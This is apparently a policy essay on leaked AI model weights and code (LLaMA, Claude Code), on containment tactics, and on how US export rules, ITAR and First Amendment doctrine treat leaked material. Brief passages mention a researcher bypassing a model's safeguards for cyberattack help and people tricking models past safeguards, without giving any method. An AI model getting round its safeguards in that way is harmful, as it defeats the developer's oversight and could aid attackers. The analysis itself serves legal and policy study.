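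Meta soon abandoned the restrictions it had tried to enforce. On July 18, 2023, it released the weights of Llama 2 free of charge for research and commercial use, and said it had received more than 100,000 requests for access to the first LLaMA (Meta, 2023). Meta's *Community-driven AI innovation comes alive with Llama 2* (2023) reports more than 150,000 download requests for the new model in its first week. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) credits the two releases with spurring many variants and puts total Llama downloads at nearly 350 million by 2024.

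It is hard to tell how much of this use came from the leak. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) compared the GitHub activity of about 6,400 language-model researchers with that of about 4,800 programmers on projects unrelated to AI. After Meta introduced LLaMA, the researchers' activity rose by 40 to 140 percent, depending on the method and the period. Some increase remained when the study counted only activity before mid-March, when OpenAI's release of GPT-4 could also have raised it.

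But the study had no direct data on who used LLaMA, and it could not distinguish leaked copies from authorized ones. Its main estimates leave out the first week after the announcement, and the torrent appeared just as that week ended, so almost all the activity it counted as following the authorized release also followed the leak.

Some early projects did not depend on the leak. *Runaway LLaMA*, a newsletter article from the time, describes a chatbot whose developer had downloaded the model legitimately. The leak probably mattered most between March and July, and to hobbyists, few of whom would have qualified for access. After July, anyone could get a newer model from Meta with permission to use it. The hundreds of millions of later downloads are therefore poor evidence of the leak's effect.

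### The Claude Code leak

Three years later, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its AI programming tool. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), a routine update on March 31 included an internal debugging file that pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage. The archive held nearly 2,000 files and 500,000 lines of code. Chaofan Shou, an intern at another company, quickly noticed it, and people were sharing copies on GitHub within hours. Anthropic blamed human error and said nobody had broken into its systems.

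*Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the leak exposed the software around the Claude models, often called a harness, but not the models' weights. The harness contains instructions for how the model uses other programs and sets some of the limits on what it does. A person with the harness still needs a model to run it with, and Anthropic kept Claude on its own servers.

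Claude Code's source code was on the public registry for three hours, according to Build Fast with AI's *Claude Code Source Code Leak* (2026). That source is a training company's blog post and is weak evidence for the exact duration. *Inside Claude Code* reported that users had already made more than 40,000 linked copies, or forks, when Anthropic removed the code.

Anthropic then sent GitHub a copyright notice. GitHub disabled more than 8,100 repositories, including the best-known copy of the leaked code and all its forks (PiunikaWeb, 2026). But the total included legitimate copies of a repository that Anthropic had made public, according to AI News' *Anthropic took down thousands of GitHub repos* (2026). Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said their removal was an accident, and the company withdrew most of its notices. The 8,100 figure therefore greatly overstates how many leaked copies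 the takedown removed.

Deleting the files could not erase everything people had learned from the leak. The code contained dozens of features that Anthropic appeared to have built but not released, including an assistant that keeps working in the background while the user is idle. A competitor who had read about these features would still know about them without the file. *Claude Code Source Leak*, a timeline on the blog of Kilo, another coding company, describes developers studying the design to build similar systems around open models.

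### Two cases outside AI

In March 2006 the Bush administration opened a website for documents captured in Iraq. Congressional Republicans had urged this, arguing that public access would help people understand the danger Saddam Hussein had posed. Broad (2006) reported in *U.S. analysts had flagged atomic data on Web site* that scientists at an American weapons laboratory later complained about sensitive nuclear information on the site. Officials quickly removed two documents but left the site open.

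About two weeks later, The New York Times asked the office of the director of national intelligence about such complaints, and the government suspended access to the whole archive. Cornwell (2006) reports in *US shuts down 'how to build a nuclear bomb' website* that the United Nations' nuclear watchdog had also complained.

The Federation of American Scientists' *NY Times Story Leads to Shutdown of Iraqi Document Site* pointed out that officials had reviewed the Iraqi documents and cleared them for release, so this was not strictly a leak. As after a leak, though, the government could stop new visitors from reading the documents but could not recover copies that earlier visitors had saved.

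A California lawsuit over DVD software addressed the legal effect of online copying more directly. The DVD Copy Control Association, an industry body, sued Andrew Bunner and others for posting DeCSS, a program that could unscramble films on DVDs. The association said the program contained its trade secrets, and a trial judge ordered the defendants to stop publishing it. In *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner* (2003), the Supreme Court of California held that the order did not violate free speech if trade-secret law justified it, and sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether the law justified the order.

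The California Court of Appeal (2004) decided that the evidence did not justify the order. By the time the association went to court, the information had probably lost its status as a trade secret. DWW's *California appellate court rules DeCSS ban unlawful*, a summary of the decision, explains that the secrecy ended because other people republished the program so quickly and widely that anyone interested could get it, not because of the first posting. The association also had not shown that lifting the order would cause further harm.

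In *Bunner*, a trade-secret case that does not decide what export rules mean, the California court considered how far the information had spread among people who wanted it. Neither set of export rules directly takes this into account. Under the court's approach, a file that sat briefly on an obscure page could remain secret, but LLaMA could not have stayed secret for long.

### Denying confirmation

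Refusing to confirm a leak works best for facts that outsiders cannot test. It works less well for engineering drawings, and even less well for model weights, because a recipient can test the weights by running them.

Meta would not tell The Verge whether the leaked weights were authentic. This achieved very little, because the engineer Matthew Di Ferrante compared them with the official version and found that they matched. Someone without an official copy could have run the leaked model and compared its performance with Meta's published results.

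Trying to suppress a file can also confirm that it is real. Meta had to identify LLaMA as its property in its notice to GitHub. When the US government closed the Iraqi archive after questions from a newspaper, it drew attention to the documents that worried the experts. The earlier removal of two documents had attracted much less attention. A government that wants readers to stay unsure whether a file is real may therefore have to leave some copies in place.

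When the originator stays silent, individual copies can still be harder to trust. The security company Trend Micro reported that criminals used the supposed source code as bait for malware after the Claude Code leak. Someone downloading from a stranger could not easily know whether a copy was complete or safe. This is an obstacle for casual users, but a skilled user can inspect the files or run them on an isolated computer.

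### Slowing the spread

Meta's fastest response to the leak was to disable the original download link, but Presser put a replacement online ninety minutes after deciding to make one. The main obstacle had been the cost of distributing such large files, and a free service removed that cost. Copying became easier still once llama.cpp had shrunk the smaller models to a few gigabytes. In the DVD case, many websites refused to remove the program even after receiving notices, according to the Supreme Court of California.

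The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also concludes, for weights in general, that a motivated person can still obtain a copy somebody has stored or posted elsewhere, even after hosts remove theirs.

These famous cases probably make containment look harder than it usually is. Leaks become famous because many people copy the information, while a file that the originator removes before anyone notices may never make the news. Nobody can therefore estimate how often quick removal works from famous leaks alone. The public learned of the two nuclear documents that officials removed early only because journalists were already investigating the site.

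Quick removal is most likely to work when the file is very large, few people have found it and it sits on a server the originator controls. A later ban on sharing helps less, but delay can still be useful if the information loses value quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones. A developer that kept stolen weights from spreading for six months would protect much of that lead, though Meta's takedowns gained only hours.

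Takedowns also did little to protect the list of unreleased features, the information in the Claude Code leak that would lose its value soonest. Competitors could learn about those features in an afternoon, before most of the copies came down.

### Keeping missing parts and know-how secret

Claude Code is the clearest example of an originator protecting what a leak left out. Engineers could learn from the leaked harness how Anthropic had organized its product, but the company kept secret the model's weights, which were the most valuable part. Anyone who wanted to use the harness with Claude therefore still needed Anthropic's servers.

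The missing pieces were much less of an obstacle after the LLaMA leak. At first many users thought the model was bad because it rambled and repeated itself. Presser traced this to the settings in Meta's sample code, which, among other things, didn't discourage repetition. He corrected them and was getting impressive results within three days of the leak. Stella Biderman, who directed the nonprofit research lab EleutherAI, expected computing power to be the "number one constraint" on people using the model. A week after the leak, the program llama.cpp had greatly reduced that problem for the smaller versions.

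Experts solved these problems, but they published their solutions, so later users did not need the same skill. The need for know-how limits who can use a leaked file only until one capable person works out how to use it and shares the method. That may take days when the task is adjusting software on a laptop, and years when it requires a factory, rare materials and failed experiments. A weapons program needs equipment and trained people as well as documents, so controls on equipment and people can keep working after a document has leaked.

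This is a strong reason to control unpublished information but a weak one to control what is already public. Anthropic did not have to recover the harness to keep Claude's weights secret. A rule that ends control only over what leaked would preserve most of the benefit. The exception is a leaked document that helps readers interpret material that is still secret, because repeating it widely could make a later leak more damaging.

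### Deterring hosts and companies

Legal threats worked better against institutions with reputations to protect. GitHub disabled 403 repositories after a single notice from Meta, and Hugging Face's chief executive warned users not to upload the weights. Stanford's researchers withheld Alpaca's weights while they talked to Meta, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, although others were already sharing the underlying model.

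LLaMA's license also gave businesses reason to be careful. Willison wrote in March 2023 that companies might not be able to build products on LLaMA legally, and he expected it to remain mainly a proof of concept unless Meta relaxed its terms. Meta relaxed them with Llama 2. The demand that followed may mean the old license had held businesses back, but Llama 2 was also a newer model that people could download without applying, so the license may not explain much of the difference.

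Deterrence is less effective against people who believe they are doing something useful. Presser distributed LLaMA under a name that reporters could easily trace, and said he was glad to have helped. The operators who ignored notices about DeCSS were also willing to take a risk. A foreign intelligence service has even less to fear from an American lawsuit.

Continued control of this kind therefore suits information that does harm mainly when large companies use it or popular websites distribute it. The threat of penalties may deter a manufacturer with international customers from using a leaked design that is useful only to such a company. But keeping companies away from the file will not stop a single criminal who can use it to cause harm at home.

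Takedowns can also remove too much. Anthropic's notice took down the work of developers who had copied only code the company had chosen to publish. GitHub had processed Meta's notice against all 403 repositories because Meta's contractor, after reviewing a sample it considered representative, said that most or all of the copies infringed to the same extent. Hosts that face legal risk may remove lawful material because checking each copy takes time.

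Biderman gave another reason to enforce restrictions after a leak. She thought that ignoring Meta's terms for sharing LLaMA would make companies less willing to share models with researchers. Pursuing the leaker might reassure other developers that restricted access can work. But Meta itself became more open after the leak, so its example does not support her prediction.

In all these AI cases, the legal threats were based on copyright and license terms. The cases show that legal risk can influence hosts and companies, but not how much export controls would add. Criminal penalties might deter companies more than copyright notices do, but they might also deter researchers who want to study a leaked model for flaws.

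### A complete file and a partial document

An engineer who finds part of a leaked drawing still has to understand it, fill in what is missing and make the object, and may discover mistakes only after an expensive test. Someone who downloads a complete set of model weights can skip most of that work, because the developer has already trained the model. They can use it without knowing why it works.

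Users can train an open or leaked model for new tasks and pass on the altered version. Its developer can publish a fix but cannot make anyone install it. By contrast, after the Claude Code leak, Anthropic could change its servers so that old copies of the harness no longer worked with Claude.

Leaked weights may reveal less than a leaked document, because a person cannot read them to learn how the developer chose its data or organized the training. Someone who steals only the weights gets a working model but not everything needed to build a better one, so it still makes sense to keep training methods secret after the weights have leaked. By contrast, engineers learned about design from the Claude Code source, which contained no model.

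What controls can achieve after a leak also depends on the hardware needed to run the model. LLaMA was small enough that hobbyists could run compressed versions of it on laptops. A much larger model might need a cluster of specialized chips, so fewer people could use a stolen copy and governments would have something physical to control. But this would not stop a state or a large company that already had the chips, and experience with llama.cpp suggests that hardware requirements can fall quickly.

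Weapons documents can also stay useful for much longer than model weights. In 2006, experts worried about Iraqi documents that described nuclear research from before the 1991 Gulf War, whereas Meta replaced LLaMA with a freely available successor less than five months after the leak. Delaying a weapons document's spread by a few months may matter little if the document stays useful for decades, but the same delay could cover much of a model's time near the frontier. However, weights are harder to hold back for those months, because everyone who downloads them has a working copy.

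## How export rules would treat leaked model weights

When LLaMA leaked in March 2023, no US export rule dealt specifically with model weights. The weights were probably subject to the EAR before the leak, since Meta had shared them only with approved applicants. Most unpublished American software is also subject to the EAR, but exporters can send most of it to most countries without a license. The leak broke Meta's terms, but if it also took the weights outside the EAR, it removed very few export restrictions.

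The Commerce Department has since applied export controls to AI models in two ways. A January 2025 rule covers the weights of the most advanced models but not online use of those models. A June 2026 letter to Anthropic restricted online use by requiring a license before any foreigner could access two of the company's models. Both measures apply only while a model is subject to the EAR, and a leak could end that status.

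### The 2025 control on weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List, the catalog of items that need a license for at least some destinations. According to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), the entry covers the weights of closed models, meaning models whose developers do not release the weights, if training took at least 10^26 computational operations. BIS used computation as a rough measure of a model's capability. Meta had trained LLaMA with far less computation than this threshold.

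AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the rule in a database of AI laws, contains the licensing terms. Exporters need a license to send covered weights to any country. BIS would normally refuse a license if the recipient had its headquarters outside the United States and eighteen listed partners, such as Canada, Germany and Japan. Companies based in those places could store weights in many other countries without a license if the facilities met strict security standards.

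The rule also covers weights that a developer produces abroad in a facility equipped with controlled chips. Such weights stay under control after someone fine-tunes them or compresses them in the way that let LLaMA run on laptops.

The entry does not cover published weights. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that this follows from the EAR's general exclusion for published technology. There is an exception for some models that developers derive from open ones. The rule uses the existing definition of "published" in § 734.7(a) rather than a special test for AI.

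In its official explanation, the Bureau of Industry and Security gave theft as a reason to control weights before anyone takes them. It wrote that sending advanced models abroad creates some risk of theft even in allied countries, and that stolen weights "can be copied and sent anywhere in the world instantaneously". Under AGORA's text, approved data centers would have to keep weights on dedicated devices and limit how fast data could leave through any interface that might expose them. They would also have thirty days to report chips stolen in transit. The licensing and data-center provisions do not specify the legal status of stolen weights, so that status depends on the general definition of "published".

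The data-center guidelines end with an exemption for "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". The government could argue that BIS chose the word "intentional" because it did not regard stolen weights as published. But the definition of "published" in § 734.7 does not mention intent, and the exemption only limits the duties of data-center operators. The word "intentional" is there so that an operator can choose to release a model but cannot excuse a security failure by pointing out that the weights are now public.

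### In force but not enforced

Accounts of the rule's status conflict. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, describes the rule as rescinded in May 2025, and AGORA labels it defunct. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives a more precise account.

GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) explains that on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it had told its staff not to enforce the rule. In one version of the press release, the department had "announced" a rescission, and in the other it had "initiated" one. Commerce later told GAO that it had only begun the process. The rule was therefore still legally in effect and in the Code of Federal Regulations in May 2026. The law firm Miller & Chevalier also reported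 in mid-2026 that the department had not formally rescinded it.

GAO concluded that the non-enforcement policy was a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. That finding does not require the department to enforce the control on weights. A company that sends covered weights abroad without a license faces little immediate risk, but the control still exists. Until Commerce finishes the repeal, this administration or a later one could start enforcing it without writing a new rule.

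### The letters to Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an is-informed letter to Anthropic. Such a letter tells one company that it needs a license for specified exports. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter to Anthropic covered any export or transfer of its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to a foreign person anywhere, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly block only foreign persons, so it disabled both models for everyone.

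*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the government acted after an Amazon researcher found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that might help people carry out cyberattacks. No weights had leaked. Anthropic replied that the same method worked on models that had been on the market for months.

The letter relied on two legal authorities, which Mayer Brown identifies:

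- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the EAR allows BIS to require a license for "any item subject to the EAR" when there is an unacceptable risk that foreign military-intelligence services in certain countries will get or use it.

Lawyers found the second authority, Section 744.22, an odd basis for a worldwide ban. It concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter also covered Canadians and Britons. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

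Lutnick partly relaxed the requirement on June 26 with a second letter, which let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a license to "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and its own foreign employees. The letter did not cover Fable 5. Both models returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

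By then a customer, Legion LegalTech, had sued in the federal court in Washington, filing its case on June 23. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the company as an American legal-software firm with developers in Canada. Legion asked the court to cancel the directive and block its enforcement, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the statute. Stagg, P.C.'s ITAR case became moot, and Legion's may have too once the models returned, though Legion could reply that Commerce might cut off its developers again.

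Lawfare's analysis calls what followed a licensing system in practice, although the President's June executive order on advanced AI called only for voluntary cooperation and disclaimed any licensing requirement. OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the arrangement (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, November 2026). Is-informed letters are confidential unless someone discloses them, as Bloomberg did with Anthropic's, so outsiders cannot easily tell which other developers have received one.

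### Stolen weights under a letter

Suppose a developer has received a letter like Anthropic's and the letter is still in force. The developer runs the model on its own servers and keeps the weights secret. A thief copies the complete weights and posts them on a file-sharing network, where anyone can download them.

The letter almost certainly covered the weights before the theft. Lawyers' doubts about whether using a model online counts as an export hardly matter when someone sends the whole file abroad. The Harvard Law Review essay questions the government's theory about online use but accepts that giving a person access to the weights is probably a release of technology. It quotes the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who called the weights "the actual technology item itself".

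Mayer Brown questions whether Anthropic's models count as "technology". Under the statute, that term includes information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, and the letter did not identify any item for which the models were necessary. Weights might fit better as software. For a leak, the classification makes little difference, because the exclusion for published material covers both technology and software.

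The better reading is that the thief has published the weights, but this depends on the disputed phrase "without restrictions", which BIS has never applied to a stolen file. A license from the developer, like the one Meta attached to LLaMA, would probably not change this reading, because strangers who download the thief's copy have not agreed to it.

The thief must also post all the weights, because any that remain unpublished stay under control. Developers usually divide a large model's weights among many files, and the model may not run if some are missing. A partial leak of weights may therefore be much less useful to its recipients than a partial leak of a document, which people can still read.

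If the complete weights are published, they are no longer subject to the EAR. Section 744.22(b) allows BIS to require licenses only for items subject to the EAR, so the letter would no longer cover the weights. The developer could send its own copy to a customer abroad. It could probably also let foreigners use the model online, because the letter restricts that use only by treating access as an export of the model. The government might answer that the online product contains other things that the thief did not take and that remain unpublished, such as newer versions or the software that runs the model efficiently.

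Commerce could also argue that the 2018 statute, which the letter cited separately, allows interim controls on emerging technology whether or not the technology is public. But BIS's own regulations place published technology outside its controls. Agencies generally have to follow their regulations until they change them, and a letter to one company is a poor way to override a definition that applies to everyone.

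The letter would do little to contain the leak even if BIS decided that the weights were not published. It requires only the developer to get a license, not a stranger who copies the file, although other parts of the EAR might still apply to the stranger.

| Who wants to send the posted weights abroad? | If they are not published | If they are published |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Needs a license under the letter | Needs no EAR license |
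| A website that BIS has notified separately | Needs a license under its own letter | Needs no EAR license |
| A stranger | Needs a license under 4E091 if the model is covered, though Commerce does not enforce that entry; otherwise only for certain destinations, recipients or uses | Needs no EAR license |

Continued control could therefore mainly burden the developer whose weights were stolen, which might have to refuse a Canadian customer who could download the same model from strangers. BIS could send letters to the main hosting sites, which responded quickly to copyright notices after earlier leaks, but not to thousands of people it cannot identify. An entry on the control list binds everyone at once, so it suits leaked weights better than a letter does, but only while the weights are subject to the EAR.

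### How one leak could free other models

A leak could also affect how the 2025 rule treats other companies' models. The rule covers a closed model only if the number of operations used to train it reaches a threshold. That threshold is 10^26 operations or the number a developer would need to match the most capable *published* model on common benchmarks, whichever is higher. BIS saw little point in restricting a closed model when anyone could download a better one.

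Suppose matching the best published model takes 2 × 10^26 operations, and a company has a closed model trained with 5 × 10^26, which needs a license. A thief then posts a rival's model that would take 8 × 10^26 operations to match. If the stolen model counts as published, the threshold rises to 8 × 10^26. The first company's model is then no longer controlled, although its weights are still secret, and neither is any other closed model below the new threshold.

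BIS would have good reason to resist this result. The threshold was meant to follow voluntary releases, but here a single crime could remove a whole class of models from control. A foreign government that wanted to buy weights from American companies might even gain by publishing a set it had stolen. But the rule refers to the ordinary definition of "published", so BIS would have trouble treating the stolen weights as published for one purpose but not for another. The reason for the threshold also still applies, since a buyer who is refused the weaker model can download the stronger one.

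AGORA's text of the rule lets a company ask BIS to confirm that its model falls below the threshold. If a competitor of the victim asked after a leak, BIS would have to decide whether the stolen model counted, and that decision might be the first official answer about stolen weights. Companies have little reason to ask while Commerce is not enforcing the rule.

### Whether Commerce could restore control

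The exclusion for published technology is part of BIS's regulations. The 2018 statute's definition of technology, as Mayer Brown quotes it, does not distinguish secret information from public information. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president restrict foreign transactions in an emergency, but its Berman Amendment bars controls on "informational materials". The EAR have no such limit, according to the Harvard Law Review essay. The exclusion therefore appears to be mainly BIS's choice, which it could change.

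BIS has written an exception to the definition for some encryption software, and it could write another for the weights of specified models, or for weights that became public through theft. It could also act quickly, as it did with the 2025 rule, which took legal effect two days before it appeared in the Federal Register. BIS invited comments on that rule afterward, although it gave companies four months to comply.

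Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce might use a holding category called 0Y521 for AI models of particular concern. This would create a public standard instead of relying on private letters. It would not bring leaked weights back under export control, because a category on the control list applies only to items subject to the EAR. To do that, BIS would also have to change the definition of "published".

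An exception limited to stolen weights would have the same weakness as DDTC's authorization requirement, since people who download a file may not know how it became public. BIS could reduce the problem by publishing a notice that names the model and identifies its weights exactly, for example by listing a short digital fingerprint that the developer computes from each file. Compressing or fine-tuning the model would change the fingerprints, so the rule would also need to cover altered copies.

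A new rule would also face the objection that requiring a license to repeat public information is unconstitutional. Legion already argues in its complaint that Fable 5 and its output are informational materials. It is uncertain whether weights deserve the same protection as a book, because people use them mainly to run a machine and cannot read them for ideas. The rule would also apply only from its effective date, so earlier lawful transfers would stay lawful and copies already abroad would remain there.

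### Weights under the ITAR and secrecy law

The ITAR would treat the same posting differently. Most general-purpose models probably fall outside its definition of technical data. The case for coverage is much stronger for the weights of a model built to guide a missile or recognize targets, which could count as technical data or as part of the military item itself.

If such weights were technical data and a thief posted them on a file-sharing network, they would stay under control under both DDTC's view and Failla's. On Failla's reading, control could end if a library also held them. A website that collects and catalogs models for the public might qualify as a library, and a university library that archived the leaked weights and let the public download them would have a stronger claim. Under the Second Circuit's 2020 opinion, readers could then pass on what they found there without an ITAR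 license.

Fine-tuning could bring the weights back under control. Training a public model on new military data changes what the model can do, so the training would probably count as a change of technical content under Leval's opinion. An engineer who adapted freely available weights for a weapon could not assume the adapted version was also public.

Because classification depends on the government's connection to the information, officials could not use the executive order to classify a company's independent commercial model just because it was dangerous. If a model made for the government was properly classified, its weights would stay classified even after a thief posted them. Federal staff might have to keep them off ordinary computers even if people outside the government were already running them.

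Weights that encoded nuclear-weapon design information could be Restricted Data even if a private company had trained the model. But officials would have to decide whether numbers that nobody can read contain the information, or whether only the model's answers do. If the model reliably produced a secret design on request, officials would have a strong argument for restricting the weights.

### Theft by one state

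An intelligence service that steals weights usually wants to keep them to itself. If it keeps them secret, the public cannot get the file, so the weights have not been published. They stay subject to the EAR, the letter still binds the developer, and the threshold for other companies' models does not change.

This makes sense in practice as well as in law. Refusing a license to the government that already has a working copy would achieve nothing, but other governments, companies and criminals still don't have the weights. The developer's duty to keep them from these groups is still worthwhile, and may matter more if the theft exposed weaknesses in the developer's security.

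The United States would also still claim jurisdiction over the stolen copy, so the EAR would apply if the thieves passed it to a company in a third country. A license requirement is unlikely to deter the intelligence service itself, but it may give a multinational company reason to refuse the file. Gibson Dunn doubted that BIS could enforce its broadest claims over models trained abroad with controlled chips. With stolen weights, BIS would have the added difficulty of proving that a foreign company's model came from them.

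If a foreign government later posted an American model's weights, it would probably end Commerce's control over them. Under DDTC's view, a comparable military model would stay controlled. This is perhaps the strongest case for an authorization requirement, because a foreign state is harder to punish than an employee or an ordinary thief.

### Using a model without having its weights

People might call it a leak when someone breaks into a customer's account, or tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards, and gets answers that the developer meant to withhold. In these cases the weights stay on the developer's servers. The developer can close the account, fix the weakness or turn the model off, as Anthropic did on June 12, but none of these steps would recover weights that someone had downloaded.

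The two Commerce measures take opposite approaches to people using a model without receiving its weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in 2025 that its new rule imposed no new restrictions on applications or programming interfaces, which provide this kind of access. So even if Commerce had been enforcing 4E091, the entry would not have stopped foreigners from using Fable 5 online. The 2026 letter, by contrast, treated access itself as an export.

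Mayer Brown notes that this departed from three BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. This suggests the bill's sponsors thought BIS lacked this power, although lawmakers sometimes propose bills to remove doubt.

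Wide online use of a model does not publish its weights. The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that § 734.7 gives Anthropic a "plausible out" because the section excludes widely disseminated software from export control. This argument seems weak for a hosted model. Millions of people may receive its answers and post them publicly, but none of them can obtain the weights or pass them on.

Distillation, in which a group trains its own model on another model's answers to a very large number of questions, is an intermediate case. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Commerce will probably argue that this risk makes online access equivalent to releasing the technology. The essay compares distillation with reconstructing a program's human-readable source code from the version that computers run, which is also possible but laborious. The EAR do not treat giving that version to a foreigner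 in the United States as a deemed export.

Distillation also produces different weights from the original. If the group posts its new model for anyone to download, it hasn't published the model it queried. The original developer's weights stay under control, and a letter covering them still applies. Under the 2025 rule, however, publishing a sufficiently capable distilled model could raise the threshold above the original model and end control of its weights, even though nobody had stolen them.

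## Whether people can be punished for repeating leaked information

Even when a leaked file is still under export control, the First Amendment limits how the government can enforce that control. The Supreme Court has repeatedly sided with people who published true information that someone else had obtained or released improperly. Those people were publishing news, however, and it is uncertain how far the same protection extends to a weapon drawing or a set of model weights. Much also depends on whether the government requires a license before someone speaks or punishes them afterward.

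### Licenses and penalties

A prior restraint is an official ban on speech that applies before anyone has spoken. The classic example is a court order against publication, and a licensing system is another. Judges are more suspicious of both than of penalties after publication. With a penalty, the speaker can publish first, and prosecutors then have to convince a jury that the publication was a crime. Under a licensing system, the public hears nothing until an official agrees. The official can block the speech by not answering, and someone who speaks without a license may be guilty even if the speech harmed nobody.

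*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of how courts might treat limits on AI, lists four safeguards that a licensing system for speech normally needs. Officials must follow clear standards and decide promptly, applicants must be able to go to court, and the government must justify any refusal. The ITAR fall short on the first two because their grounds for refusal and deadlines are open-ended. The firm Stagg, P.C. told the Supreme Court that the regulations also prevent courts from reviewing a refusal. According to the firm, the government had acknowledged that its control on technical data implicates the First Amendment. A person who knowingly publishes without a license faces up to twenty years in prison.

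Penalties must also pass a constitutional test. If a law targets what people say, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, which means the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. If a law targets something else, such as what a computer program does, and restricts speech only as a side effect, courts apply intermediate scrutiny, which means the government only has to show that the law serves an important interest and fits it reasonably closely.

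Congress could therefore make controls on leaked information easier to defend under the First Amendment by dropping the license requirement. A statute that punished people for knowingly publishing a working design for a chemical weapon would probably still face strict scrutiny, but a jury would decide whether the publisher had broken it, and no licensing officer could delay lawful publication. The Commerce Department's rules raise the licensing problem less often because they exclude published technology, an exclusion that the Harvard Law Review essay traces to First Amendment values.

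### News that someone else obtained unlawfully

In 1971, The New York Times and The Washington Post began publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War that the military analyst Daniel Ellsberg had copied without permission. The Nixon administration asked the courts to stop them. In *New York Times v. United States*, the Supreme Court refused by six votes to three because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying a prior restraint. The justices in the majority gave different reasons, and courts often use Justice Potter Stewart's test, which the Second Circuit quoted in *Stagg P.C. v. United States Department of State*. That test allows a prior restraint only if publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people.

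The Court did not decide whether the government could punish the newspapers afterward. Justice Byron White, in an opinion that Stewart joined, thought existing criminal statutes might allow it. The government never charged either newspaper.

In *The Florida Star v. B. J. F.* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a name that officials had released by mistake. A Florida sheriff's department had put a police report with a rape victim's full name in its press room, despite signs there telling reporters not to publish such names. A small newspaper printed the name, and a jury awarded the victim damages under a state law that banned this. The Court overturned the award. It held that the government may not punish a newspaper for publishing true, lawfully obtained information about a matter of public significance, unless punishment serves "a state interest of the highest order".

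The Court thought the department should have guarded its files better, and that punishing people for repeating information already available to the public was unlikely to protect anyone's privacy. But it declined to rule that the government can never punish truthful publication. In a footnote, it left open whether the government can punish publication when the newspaper or its source broke the law to get the information.

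The U.S. Supreme Court answered part of this question in *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001). An unknown person had secretly recorded a mobile phone call between two officials of a Pennsylvania teachers' union during pay negotiations. The head of a local taxpayers' group received the recording and gave it to a radio host, Fred Vopper, who played it on the air. The majority held that "a stranger's illegal conduct" does not remove the protection for speech about a matter of public concern.

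The government had argued that punishing broadcasters would discourage eavesdroppers by making their recordings less useful. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press quotes Justice John Paul Stevens's reply that a law may on rare occasions suppress one person's speech to deter another person's crime, but that this was not one of those occasions. The best argument for DDTC's authorization requirement is similar, since the requirement would restrict later readers partly so that nobody gains by leaking. The government could argue that a foreign arms buyer who pays for a leak is one of those rare occasions. That is more plausible for a missile design than for a phone call about teachers' pay, but the government would have to show that restricting readers deters leakers.

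The vote in *Bartnicki* was six to three, but two justices in the majority agreed only to a narrow holding. Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, stressed that the broadcasters had obtained the recording lawfully and that the call was of unusual public concern because one speaker had talked about using violence. The majority also said it did not need to decide how the law should treat trade secrets.

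### What the cases leave open for technical data

None of these cases involved instructions for making anything. The theft of a missile design is news, but the exact thickness of the missile's heat shield usually isn't. Technical details can still matter to public debate, for example if a leaked test report shows that an expensive weapon does not work. A court would probably have to consider what a particular detail contributes to that debate, and the Supreme Court has never explained how to judge this for engineering data.

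In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), a case about computer files for 3D-printed guns, the Third Circuit read *Bartnicki* narrowly. The Third Circuit is the federal appeals court for New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware. The judges noted that the recording in *Bartnicki* captured a conversation about a public issue and that people shared it to tell others what it contained. They compared computer code instead to aeronautical charts, which courts have treated as technical tools rather than expression.

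A leaked engineering drawing falls between the recording and the chart. Engineers read drawings partly to learn what their colleagues decided, but mostly to make the part. The comparison with charts also has limits, because the best-known chart cases concerned whether a publisher had to pay for an accident caused by a faulty chart. A court can hold a publisher responsible for errors without accepting that the government may ban accurate charts.

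The law can sometimes prohibit publishing information even when it concerns the public. In the New Jersey Supreme Court's *Charles Kratovil v. City of New Brunswick*, a journalist wanted to publish a city official's exact home address, which he had obtained lawfully. The court agreed that the address was true and concerned a public matter, but it let the state prohibit publication because the law protecting officials from reprisals served an interest of the highest order and was narrow enough. The government could use the same reasoning to argue that a journalist may report on a leaked weapon design but may not publish the measurements needed to build the weapon.

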